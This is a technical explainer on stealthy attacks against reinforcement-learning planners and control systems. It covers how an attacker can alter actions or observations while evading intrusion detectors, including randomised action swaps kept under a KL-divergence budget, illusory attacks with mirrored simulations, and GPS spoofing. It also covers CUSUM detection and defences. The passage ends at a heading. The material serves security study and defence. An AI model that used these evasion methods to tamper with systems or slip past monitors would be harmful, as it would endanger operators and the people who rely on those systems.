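# Stealthy attacks on planning systems and secure planning with model-free reinforcement learning

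## What is a stealthy attack on a planning system?

A planning system, such as a warehouse robot fetching a shelf or an autopilot flying a route, chooses actions one after another to finish a task. Most planning systems must also respect limits, such as areas to avoid. A stealthy attack deliberately changes the system's actions, or the information it receives, so that it fails at the task or breaks its limits while its monitors detect nothing unusual. The subject draws on control engineering, where published work on hidden sabotage of industrial plants goes back at least to 2009, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. Papers call the defended system the controller, the agent or the victim; here, "planner" covers all three, and "attacker" means whoever alters the planner's actions or observations.

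### A robot that slips

An example in *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2020) shows what makes such an attack possible. A robot moves on a seven-by-nine grid, and at each step the planner orders it to go North, South, East or West. The robot moves in the ordered direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

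Suppose the planner orders North and an attacker changes the order to East. The robot now goes east with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1. An observer sees the robot go east after the planner ordered North, which happens one time in ten without an attacker. If the attacker changes only one North order in a hundred, more than nine in ten of these eastward moves still follow unaltered orders (0.99 × 0.1 against 0.01 × 0.8), and the observer can't tell from any single move whether the order was changed.

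The disguise is imperfect. A robot that the attacker sends east slips south one time in ten, which never happens when the robot follows the planner's order to go north. Whether this exposes the attacker depends on what the monitor records.

The usual monitor is an intrusion detection system (IDS), which raises an alarm when behaviour departs from the expected. Random errors can also trigger false alarms. Bozkurt and colleagues consider a rule that raises an alarm whenever more than one unexpected move falls within four time steps. For a robot that slips one time in ten, the probability of an alarm in any given window is 0.0523 even without an attack, and the first false alarm comes after 47 steps on average. The grid robot slips twice as often, so the same calculation gives a probability of 0.18 per window and a first false alarm after about 15 steps. Every alarm requires a close inspection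 with significant overhead, so an operator has good reason to loosen the rule, but an attacker can exploit whatever deviations the rule then tolerates.

### The planner's problem

The standard model for this kind of task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) defines an MDP by its states S, actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), reward r(s, a) and distribution over starting states. For the robot, a state is the cell it stands in, an action is one of the four orders, and P contains the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

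A good policy earns a high return, the sum of all rewards along a run. Later rewards usually count for less. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is five steps away counts as 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. With γ = 0.999, the value in Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, it counts as about 9.95, so the planner has to account for what happens hundreds of steps ahead.

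A planner must also respect constraints, which are limits that hold whatever the reward. A constraint can be stated as a safety cost, a number added for each breach and tracked separately from the reward. The planner then seeks the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays below a set limit. Bozkurt and colleagues instead write the constraint into the task itself, using linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about whole runs. One of their tasks is, in effect, "visit b, c, d and e in that order, and always avoid a". A run that enters cell a even once fails the task, whatever else it does.

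### Learning without a model

A planner that knows the transition probabilities P can compute its best policy directly. Often P is unknown because nobody has measured how the floor behaves in every cell. Model-free reinforcement learning instead learns a policy from experienced transitions and rewards, without estimating P.

The classic method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The number is a running estimate of the Q-function: the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the planner has four items, namely the state s, the action a, the reward r and the new state s′, and it corrects one entry of the table:

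Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the planner in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the entry towards the new estimate.

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the table entry for ordering North in some cell is 4. The robot goes north and collects no reward, and the best entry for the new cell is 8. The new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the entry moves halfway from 4 to 7.2, to 5.6. The next time the planner orders North in the same cell, the robot slips east into a cell whose best entry is 2. The evidence is now 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the entry falls to 3.7.

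A single slip changes the entry a lot at this learning rate, so the designer lowers α during training. Bozkurt and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.05. With a small α, the entry settles near the average of the outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs. That average reflects the slip probabilities even though nobody wrote them down. Once the table has settled, the policy takes the action with the highest entry.

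The update does not record why the robot ended up where it did. If an attacker changes a North command to East, the planner still records the result as an outcome of North.

### What the attacker alters and what the attacker knows

Wu and colleagues list five targets for attacks on learned planners: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. A finished planner interacts with its surroundings only through its observations and actions, so an attacker who controls either can do harm without changing the planner's code.

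In an action attack, the attacker replaces the planner's chosen action with another before it takes effect, but the planner still receives the true state afterwards. Russo and Proutiere assume that the attacker can read the state and the chosen action, and that the planner cannot observe which action took effect. They consider two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker who knows both the transition probabilities and the planner's policy can compute the most damaging attack, because to the attacker the planner and its world together form another MDP. An attacker who knows neither can learn an attack by reinforcement learning, much as the planner learned its task. Russo and Proutiere also assume that the planner calculates its reward from the state and the action it chose, not the action that took effect, so the reward gives no extra evidence of the swap.

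Bozkurt and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who has full knowledge of the planner's strategy, the task and the intrusion detection system (IDS). Real attackers will often know less, but the assumption is sensible for designing a defence because a guarantee against the best-informed attacker also covers those who know less.

An observation attack changes what the planner receives but not the true state. For example, the robot stands in one cell, but the planner receives the coordinates of the cell to the west and issues an order that would have been right there. To choose a harmful false observation, the attacker needs to know the true state and have some idea of how the planner responds to each observation, either from the policy itself or from watching the planner act. These attacks are harder to defend against because, as Russo and Proutiere point out, the planner's problem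 becomes a partially observable one, in which it has to act without direct access to the state, and robust policies for such problems are hard to find.

An attacker who controls both the robot's commands and its sensor readings can push the robot east and then report that it went north. The readings may then show no trace of the attack. This attack requires the most knowledge, because the forged readings have to match what the sensors would have shown without it. The attacker needs either a good model of the system or a recording of it in normal operation.

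### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers studied forms of stealthy attack before anyone applied the idea to learned planners, and Bozkurt and colleagues cite that work as their starting point. In a replay attack, which Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed in 2009, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while doing damage. In a covert attack, which Roy Smith described in a 2015 article, the attacker adds a signal to the commands and uses a model of the plant to subtract the signal's effects from the readings. In a false-data injection attack, the attacker adds errors to the sensor readings that distort the estimate of the plant's state while keeping the built-in error check below its alarm threshold.

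Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case outside the laboratory. It reached the industrial controllers of the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and interfered with their operation while sending the monitoring systems recorded readings from normal operation. Stuxnet therefore attacked both lines, using a replay on the observation side.

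The clearest public case of an attack on observations alone is the takeover of a drone through its GPS. Civil GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate, or "spoof", them. In June 2012, a team under Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas at Austin used spoofing to take over a civilian drone in flight. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), a notice from the team's own research group, describes this as the first such takeover. Iran had claimed a similar capture of a US military drone some months earlier, but University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* treats that claim as unproven.

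Two years later, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) gave the full analysis. A spoofer has to get past both the GPS receiver and the navigation system's own estimator, which the paper presumes can compare GPS with other sensors. The paper considers overt strategies, which ignore these checks, and covert ones, which try to evade them. The spoofer falsifies only the reported position, but the aircraft then corrects for an error it does not have, so its true position moves too. In principle, the aircraft can end up far from its flight plan without triggering an alarm. A cruder field test achieved capture and rudimentary control of a small rotorcraft, which then built up navigation errors it could not recover from and crashed.

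Spoofing has since become a routine problem for airlines. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 193% more reported GPS spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023. Reported incidents of jamming, which drowns out the signal instead of forging it, rose 67%. Some of the increase in reports may come from crews learning what to look for. Crews notice jamming quickly because the signal disappears. Spoofing is harder to spot and sometimes sets off no cockpit warning, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

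The European regulator EASA (2026) looks for spoofing by searching the positions that aircraft broadcast for jumps too fast to be physically possible. This catches crude spoofing but would miss a false position that drifts at a believable speed.

### What "stealthy" can mean

An attack can evade one check but be easily caught by another, and the literature uses "stealthy" in three different senses.

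Bozkurt and colleagues call an attack stealthy if a given intrusion detection system (IDS) does not detect it. Anyone with access to that IDS can test whether an attack qualifies. But stealth in this sense is fragile, since an attack tuned to one alarm rule may be detected as soon as the operator installs a different one.

In other work, a stealthy attack is one that causes no visible loss of reward. For example, the robot might reach its goal in the usual number of steps after cutting through a cell it had to avoid. Its return would look normal, and only its safety cost would rise. An operator who monitors only the reward would miss the attack, but a running total of the safety cost would reveal it immediately.

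Russo and Proutiere define stealth by statistical closeness so that the definition doesn't depend on one particular monitor. An attack is stealthy to the extent that the system's behaviour under attack is hard to distinguish from its normal behaviour with any test. They contrast this with a common approach, borrowed from work on fooling image classifiers, of limiting the size of each change in the hope that small changes go unnoticed. They argue that such a limit doesn't guarantee stealth, because detectability depends on the detection method and the dynamics of the process. For example, a steering error of one degree, always to the left, is soon noticeable on a machine that normally runs straight, but a much larger error could go unnoticed in a gusty crosswind.

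The measure of stealth is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how easily samples from one probability distribution can be told from samples of another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ). This is the average evidence that one sample from p provides against the claim that it came from q.

For example, someone might claim that a coin is fair when it lands heads 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 per toss. An observer who suspects exactly this bias needs about 150 tosses on average to reach odds of twenty to one against the fair coin, because those odds correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 and about eight tosses are enough. A cheat is therefore less likely to be caught with the 60% coin, especially if they stop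 early. Russo and Proutiere apply the same reasoning to a planner's successive states, where the average divergence per step, which they call the information rate, determines how long even the best detector needs.

If the attacked process can produce an outcome x that the normal process never produces, q(x) is zero and the divergence is infinite. For example, a single tail proves that a coin is not two-headed. The grid robot's southward slip is such an outcome. Away from the walls, a robot ordered North never slips south by chance, but swapping that order for any other will sometimes send it south. By the statistical measure, the attack is therefore as detectable as an attack can be, even if the attacker swaps only one order in a hundred. The four-step alarm rule counts the southward step as an ordinary slip, because it counts unexpected moves and ignores their direction.

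## How can altered actions pass for ordinary chance?

Replacing a planner's action does harm only if it changes the states that follow, and those changes leave some evidence of the attack. The attacker therefore has to balance damage against evidence. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) studied this trade-off for an attacker who can replace the control signal on its way to the plant and a controller that can use any detection algorithm. Russo and Proutiere studied the same trade-off in Markov decision processes (MDPs) and showed how to compute attacks that do a lot of damage while leaving little evidence.

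### The attacker's problem as an MDP

In the MDP that a planner with a fixed policy π and its world form for the attacker, the state is the pair (s, a) of true state and chosen action. The attacker's action is ā, the action that takes effect, which may be the same as a. The next pair follows with probability

P(s′, a′ | s, a, ā) = π(a′ | s′) P(s′ | s, ā)

The next state depends on the action that took effect, and the planner chooses its next action from that state as usual. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the planner's, the attacker wants the planner to do as badly as possible. Because the planner calculates its reward from the action it chose, a swap lowers its reward only on later steps, through the states the swap leads to.

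Since this is an ordinary MDP, the attacker can do as well with a fixed rule φ(ā | s, a) as with any rule that uses the whole history. The fixed rule gives the probability of substituting action ā when the chosen action in state s is a.

Russo and Proutiere also put a ceiling on the damage. From any starting state, the discounted loss is at most

2γR* / (1 − γ)² × max TV( P(· | s, a), P(· | s, ā) )

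where R* is the largest reward possible in one step. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If no swap changes the next state much, no attack can do much harm. The ceiling is very loose, though. With γ = 0.95, it exceeds the largest loss that could ever occur once the distance passes about 0.05.

This ceiling does not depend on the planner's policy. Russo and Proutiere take that as a hint that a robust policy may not always exist, in which case detecting the attack may be better. The inference is weak, because some policies could still lose far less than others under the same ceiling. But detection is worth studying whether or not robust policies exist.

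### Why small changes can be conspicuous

In an action attack, a limit on the size of each change keeps the substitute action ā within some distance ε of the chosen action a. The limit makes the attacker's problem easy to solve because it only shortens the list of allowed actions. It helps the attacker hide only if the planner compares the signal with a reference, using a distance measure that the attacker knows.

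In the inventory problem that Russo and Proutiere use in their tests, a large change to an order can be invisible in the next day's stock. The warehouse has room for 35 items. Each day the planner orders stock, and random demand, averaging six items, reduces it. With 30 items in store, an order for 5 and an order for 15 both fill the warehouse, so changing one to the other does not affect the distribution of the next day's stock.

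Suppose the warehouse is empty, the planner orders five items and the attacker changes the order to six. On about one day in 400 there is no demand, so six items remain. An order for five cannot produce that stock level, so the single extra item exposes the attack. Cutting the order from five to four never exposes it, because slightly higher demand would explain any resulting stock level. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can therefore reduce orders in this warehouse, but can increase them only when the warehouse has no room for the extra items.

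If the grid robot slips south when noise could not have pushed it that way, the slip proves that its action was altered. An attacker is therefore hardest to detect when noise can push the system into any state, because no single move is then proof of an attack.

### Detection as a race against false alarms

An attack may begin at any time, and the monitor has to detect the change in the statistics of the process. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field. The monitor is designed to minimize the expected delay between the change and the alarm for the worst-case starting time, while keeping the mean time between false alarms above a set limit.

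The standard rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each step the monitor scores what it has just seen:

z = ln [ P^φ(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ]

Here P^φ is the distribution of the next state under attack, averaged over the attacker's substitutes. The score is positive if the move is more likely under attack than in normal operation, and negative if it is less likely. The monitor adds the scores up but never lets the total fall below zero:

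c ← max(0, c + z)

CUSUM raises the alarm when the running total c reaches a threshold h. In normal operation the average score is negative, so c keeps dropping back to zero, but under attack the average is positive and c climbs. CUSUM can build up weak evidence over hundreds of steps, whereas a window-based alarm, such as the four-step rule for the grid robot, discards everything older than its window.

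Xie and colleagues give an example using random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1 after 500 samples. The shift is too small to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 samples later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it raised a false alarm at sample 112.

Each extra unit of threshold multiplies the mean time to a false alarm by roughly e, about 2.7. A monitor that should average T steps between false alarms therefore needs a threshold of about ln T. If the total climbs by I per step under attack, the expected delay is roughly

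ln T / I

For very large T no monitor can do better than this, and CUSUM achieves it. Russo and Proutiere call an attack ε-stealthy if I, the information rate, is at most ε. In full, the rate is the KL divergence between the next-state distributions with and without the attack, averaged over the states and actions that occur while the attack is running:

I(π, φ) = E [ KL( P^φ(s, a), P(s, a) ) ]

Even an obvious swap of actions adds little to this average if it happens in a state the system rarely visits. The planner's policy also affects the average, because it helps determine which states the system visits. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes the same point about changes in an MDP generally. A planner could therefore choose its policy partly to make tampering easier to detect.

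The monitor needs the attacker's rule φ to calculate the score z, and no real operator would know that rule. An attack that stays hidden from this ideal monitor for a long time will therefore stay hidden at least as long, on average, from a realistic monitor with the same false-alarm limit.

### A worked example

In an example invented for this report, a robot moves in the ordered direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. It can move in any direction by chance, even backwards, so no single move proves an attack.

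Suppose the attacker changes every North to East. An eastward move now has probability 0.7 instead of 0.1, a northward move 0.1 instead of 0.7, and the other two directions are as likely as before. The information rate is

I = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.17

nats per step, a nat being the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps on average, the expected delay is ln 10,000 / 1.17, or about 8 steps.

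A direct calculation is consistent with this. While the planner orders North, each eastward move adds 1.95 to the CUSUM total and each northward move subtracts 1.95, though the total never falls below zero. With the threshold set five eastward moves above zero, detection takes 8.1 steps on average under attack, and false alarms occur about once in 33,000 steps without an attack.

Now let the attacker swap only one order in ten, at random. Eastward moves have probability 0.16 and northward moves 0.64, so

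I = 0.64 ln(0.64/0.7) + 0.16 ln(0.16/0.1) ≈ 0.018

and the formula gives a delay of about 516 steps. The attacker makes a tenth as many swaps and gives away about a sixty-fifth of the evidence per step.

The figure of 516 overstates the detection delay because the formula ln T / I holds for a fixed attack as T grows without limit. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that the formula fails when the attacker knows the operator's false-alarm limit and chooses a change faint enough to suit it. Faint changes also cause fewer false alarms, so the monitor can use a threshold h lower than ln T. The paper's more exact expressions are (eʰ − h − 1) / D for the mean time to a false alarm, where D is the divergence taken in the opposite direction, and (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / I for the delay. For the robot, with 10,000 steps between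 false alarms, the two methods compare as follows.

| Orders swapped | I, nats per step | Delay by ln T / I | Delay by the expressions of Ramtin and colleagues | Altered orders by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.17 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.018 | 516 | 230 | 23 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0002 | 45,500 | 3,600 | 36 |

In the last row, the simple formula gives a delay of 45,500 steps, which is far too long because a false alarm would come well before then. The corrected delay of 3,600 steps is still a problem for the operator. An alarm would come after 10,000 steps even without an attack, so an alarm is only weak evidence of tampering.

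Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to T instead of ln T, and they show that this happens when the divergence shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. A covert attacker can therefore do very little at each step. For faint attacks, the divergence grows with the square of the swap rate, so their results imply that the number of orders the attacker can alter covertly grows as the square root of T. If an operator makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, the attacker can make about ten times as many swaps.

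The effect of 36 wrong moves in 3,600 steps depends on the task. A robot fetching shelves would probably recover from each of them, but a single wrong move can cause failure if the robot must never enter a certain cell.

### Finding the best hidden attack

The attacker's full problem is to maximise damage while keeping I below a limit ε. This is hard to solve directly because the attacker's rule φ appears inside the logarithm and also determines how often each state occurs. Russo and Proutiere therefore replace I with an upper bound:

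I(π, φ) ≤ Ī(π, φ) = E [ KL( P(s, ā), P(s, a) ) ]

The original rate compares the whole mixture of attacked and unattacked moves with normal behaviour, while the bound compares each substitute action with the chosen one separately and averages the results. Each divergence then depends only on the state, the chosen action and the substitute, so the attacker can look it up in a table.

That turns the problem into a linear program, in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers routinely solve even large programs of this kind. The unknowns are frequencies ξ(s, a, ā), which measure how often action a is chosen in state s and ā is carried out. They must be consistent with how the system moves between states. The sum of ξ × KL must not exceed ε, and ξ must be zero for any swap that could produce an impossible outcome. Dividing ξ(s, a, ā) by the total frequency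 of (s, a) gives the probability of each substitute. The program also uses a discounted version of Ī, so that evidence and damage are calculated from the same frequencies. This version approaches the long-run rate as the discount factor approaches 1.

The best attack is in general randomised. A deterministic attacker has to make the same choice each time the same state and action come up. In the robot example, its rate is therefore either 1.17 or 0 wherever the planner orders North, so a limit of 0.1 would rule out the attack there. A randomising attacker can swap actions just often enough to reach the limit.

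Randomising has a further advantage that the upper bound, Ī, does not reflect. Normal moves make the altered ones mixed in with them harder to detect, and as the attacker makes fewer swaps, the true information rate, I, falls faster than the number of swaps. For the robot with one order in ten swapped, Ī is 0.117 but I is only 0.018. An attacker who kept Ī down to 0.018 would swap only about one order in 65, which is much more cautious than necessary.

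Russo and Proutiere offer a second linear program that finds the smallest Ī among all attacks that push the planner's average reward below a chosen level. They suggest using this minimum to measure how hard attacks are to detect, and an operator could use it to compare policies. But the measure is optimistic because Ī overstates the evidence, so the hardest attack to detect may be much harder to detect than it indicates.

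Other evidence can raise the information rate. If the planner receives its reward from the environment, and that reward depends on the action that actually took effect, the rate gains a second term for the divergence between the reward distributions. If rewards are deterministic, a wrong reward would reveal the attack immediately. An independent reading of what the motors did would presumably help in the same way.

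### Tests on a warehouse and a linear system

Russo and Proutiere tested three attacks on the warehouse. The first could change an order by up to three items. The second was the randomised attack from the linear program, with ε = 0.21. The third was deterministic and was penalised for evidence of the attack. Both sides used a discount factor of 0.95, and each attack began once stock levels had settled into their usual pattern. Russo and Proutiere tuned all three attacks to do similar damage and averaged the results over 100 simulations.

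The randomised attack took roughly three times as long to detect as the size-limited attack, even though Russo and Proutiere had helped the size-limited attack by barring it from making swaps with impossible outcomes. The deterministic attack showed the all-or-nothing behaviour that theory predicts, with a long-run information rate of around 0.56 when the penalty weight was below about 12 and zero when it was above that.

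The experiments used both CUSUM, which was given the attack, and a monitor that had to estimate the attack from up to the last 190 steps. One simulated warehouse with a known model is weak evidence that the factor of three would hold in other systems. The ranking of the attacks is more believable because it follows from the theory.

Many control systems have continuous states, and engineers often describe them with a linear model:

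x(t+1) = A x(t) + B (u(t) + ū(t)) + w(t)

Here x is the state, u the planner's action, ū the attacker's addition and w random Gaussian noise. If ū is a fixed function of the state, the evidence of an attack at each step is half the square of the push ū gives the system, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A push of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats of evidence, and a push of 0.1 standard deviations gives 0.005 nats. The same push is therefore much easier to hide in a noisy system.

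The attacker minimises the average evidence minus a weight β times the damage, where damage is the squared distance of the state from its target of zero. Russo and Proutiere prove that below a critical value β* an optimal hidden attack exists, and that adding Gaussian noise to the push always improves on the best deterministic attack. Above β*, the attacker would do best to make the system unstable, which is impossible to hide.

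In a two-dimensional example, the critical value of β was about 0.373. Without an attack, this system was very stable, and even the slower of its two modes of deviation shrank to about 13% of its size at each step. As β approached 0.373, the attacked system neared instability, where deviations no longer die out. The damage and the information rate both rose steeply, so an attacker cannot severely damage this system while keeping the rate of evidence low.

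### Learned attacks on vehicle controls

These calculations assume that the attacker knows the system or at least can estimate the relevant probabilities. In *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and Shi (2025) instead trained an attacker by trial and error on a simulated vehicle following a set path. The vehicle's state is its position and heading, and the attacker adds false values to both of its controls, speed and steering angle.

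At each step, the attacker's reward is the squared deviation from the path, minus the energy used, plus a bonus if the detector raises no alarm. The detector uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that combines a model's prediction with sensor readings, to compare the vehicle's estimated state before and after each measurement. It raises an alarm when a chi-squared test finds the difference too large for normal noise, and an attack counts as stealthy if it does not trigger this one detector.

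Wang and colleagues compared two standard learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), in one scenario with long attacks and another with short attacks. Recall is the share of attacked steps that the detector flagged.

| Scenario | Algorithm | Recall | Energy per attacked step | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attacks | SAC | 7.1% | 10,007 | 3,154 |
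| Long attacks | PPO | 8.3% | 4,079 | 1,362 |
| Short attacks | SAC | 13.4% | 10,005 | 3,215 |
| Short attacks | PPO | 15.2% | 4,450 | 1,460 |

Wang and colleagues prefer PPO, which trained more stably and scored better on the combined reward. SAC used well over twice the energy, but it did more than twice the damage and was slightly harder to detect, so an attacker with plenty of energy would choose it.

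A detector with 7% recall flags 7% of attacked steps, so if alarms came independently, it would raise its first alarm after about 14 of them. Whether the operator should act on that alarm depends on how often the detector also goes off in normal driving, which Wang and colleagues do not report. If it wrongly flags 5% of normal steps, the attack is well hidden from anyone who looks at alarms one at a time, though a running total like CUSUM's might still pick up the excess. If it wrongly flags one normal step in a thousand, the attack is obvious within seconds or minutes, depending on the length of a step.

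The study also criticises an existing defence. In *A Secure Robot Learning Framework for Cyber Attack Scheduling and Countermeasure*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) designed a three-layer controller for a car-like robot. A conventional controller follows the path, a learned attacker adds false data to its commands under an energy budget, and a learned defender adds corrections that cancel the attack. They proved that the robot remains stable under the learned defence, which they tested in simulation and on a real robot.

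Wang and colleagues object that the 2023 attacker did not try to hide, and that the defender learned to counter only that attacker. Its performance against attacks of a different frequency, strength or pattern is unknown. They also doubt that the stability proof is sufficient for a wider range of attacks, especially attacks on sensors, because the learning may then fail to converge. A real defender can rarely know the attacker's full model.

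These are fair questions, but Wang and colleagues did not answer them. Their vehicle ran a conventional controller, and they never tested their attacker against the learned defence. Their results also leave out the 2023 attack, so no direct comparison supports the claim that their attack is more harmful because it also hides. The objection about training against one opponent is the more serious of the two, because a defender trained only against a conspicuous attacker has had no need to learn what to do when its detector raises no alarm.

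## How can false observations go unnoticed?

An attacker who alters observations, unlike one who alters actions, controls what the planner sees. To go unnoticed, the attacker has to keep the false observations consistent with the planner's actions. If the planner orders a push to the right, the next false observation has to show what that push would normally do, whatever has happened to the real machine.

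Earlier attacks on observations mostly limited the size of each change and paid little attention to how one observation followed from the last. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the statistical evidence of tampering in the whole sequence of observations.

### A budget for evidence

A planner's history is everything it has observed and done in a run so far. Histories follow one distribution, ρ, in normal operation and another, ρ_ν, when an attacker uses a rule ν to choose false observations. The rule can depend on the true state and on the history. An ε-illusory attack is the rule that makes the planner's expected return as low as possible while keeping

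KL( ρ, ρ_ν ) ≤ ε

The budget ε covers a whole run, whereas the information rate measures evidence per step. The budget also limits how well any detector can perform. A detector that raises a false alarm in 3% of normal runs can flag at most about 17% of attacked runs when ε = 0.1, and about 6% when ε = 0.01. When ε = 0, it flags attacked runs exactly as often as normal ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack. An operator who watches many runs can accumulate evidence of an imperfect attack, but not of a perfect one.

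The normal distribution comes first in this divergence, whereas Russo and Proutiere put the attacked one first. Franzmeyer and colleagues took their order from Christian Cachin's 1998 theory of steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking data. Russo and Proutiere's measure becomes infinite if an attack has any chance of producing an outcome that is impossible in normal operation. With the order reversed, the divergence can stay within ε even if histories that never occur in normal operation have a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−ε) under attack, or about 10% when ε is 0.1. Such an attack could therefore be detected with certainty in about one run out of ten.

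### A one-step example

A one-step task shows how much an attacker gives up to stay hidden. The task starts in a rare state with probability 1/3 or a common state with probability 2/3. The planner observes the state and picks one of two actions, and a different one is right in each state. If a wrong action gives no reward, the returns Franzmeyer and colleagues give correspond to a reward of 2 for the right action in the rare state and 1/2 in the common one. A planner that sees the true state then gets an average reward of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

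An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the return to 0, but the planner then sees the rare state in two-thirds of runs instead of one-third. An observer who suspects exactly this attack reaches odds of twenty to one that it is happening after about 13 runs.

To keep the frequencies right, the attacker has to report one common start as rare for every rare start it reports as common. Rare starts make up a third of runs, so the attacker can lie about all of them and half of the common starts, and the planner still sees the rare state a third of the time. In the remaining third of runs, the attacker has to report the common state truthfully, and the planner earns 1/2. The planner's return is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

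The attack is this effective because two-thirds of the planner's normal return comes from the rare state, which the attacker can always lie about. If the right action earned a reward of 1 in both states, the same lies would leave the planner with a return of 1/3.

An attacker who accepts some evidence can lie about more of the common starts:

| Common starts reported as rare | How often the planner sees the rare state | Return | Divergence per run, nats |
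|---|---|---|---|
| Half (perfect illusory attack) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Three-quarters | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.057 |
| All | 2/3 | 0 | 0.231 |

Halving the remaining return costs the attacker 0.057 nats, and removing the other half costs about three times as much again.

A planner can resist an attack that it can't detect. If it ignored its observations and always chose the right action for the rare state, it would earn an expected reward of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 whatever the attacker did, but it would also earn only 2/3 when nobody was attacking.

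The example depends on the planner not receiving its true reward. A planner that did receive it could detect the attack by comparing it with the predictions of its learned Q-function. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that, once in use, the planner can judge its reward only from its own history, which the attacker has already corrupted. This is realistic for many robots, because their designers calculate rewards only during training.

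### Perfect attacks on longer tasks

Perfect illusory attacks on longer tasks are simple if the starting states are symmetric. In CartPole, a standard test problem, a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The pole starts almost upright and is as likely to lean slightly left as slightly right. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting state, then shows the planner a simulation that starts from this mirrored state and responds normally to the planner's actions.

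The planner balances the simulated pole, but its actions also move the real cart. If the real pole leans left, the planner sees it lean right and moves the cart right, which makes the real pole fall faster. The observations the planner receives have the same probability distribution as in normal operation.

This attack requires no training and no knowledge of how the planner makes its decisions. The attacker must control every observation and have an accurate simulator, which is easy to get for a test problem but much harder to get for a real machine. The false observations also hide the failure only until someone notices it another way, such as by seeing that the pole has fallen.

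### Training an imperfect attack

When ε is above zero, the attacker has to learn how to spend the budget. Franzmeyer and colleagues use dual ascent, a standard method for optimisation under a limit. It puts a price λ on evidence and alternates between two updates. First the attacker improves its rule by reinforcement learning, with a low return for the planner counting in its favour and evidence counting against it at the current price. Then the price changes:

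λ ← max( 0, λ + α [ KL( ρ, ρ_ν ) − ε ] )

The price rises while the attack is over budget and falls while it is under, and α sets the size of the adjustment.

The divergence is hard to measure because it compares distributions over whole histories, and even a distribution over single observations takes a lot of data to estimate. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite an error that shrinks as N^(−4/(4+d)) for N samples and d dimensions. Halving that error takes 4 times as many samples when an observation consists of 4 numbers, as in CartPole, and about 38 times as many when it consists of 17.

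The larger tests used an estimate of the divergence. This estimate was the average, over the last 50 steps, of the squared distance between each false observation and the one that normal dynamics would have produced from the previous false observation and the planner's action. Jain's (2024) master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the exact formulation and extended it to two time steps. Each further step is harder because its terms depend on the entire history.

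The stand-in rewards observations that are only nearly right, which can leave the attack detectable. The four simulators in the larger tests have no randomness after the starting state, so a detector with an exact copy of the simulator could expose any departure from it. The learned attack is safe only from detectors with a less precise model of normal behaviour. The mirror-image attack would also evade a detector with an exact copy.

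### Tests against a detector

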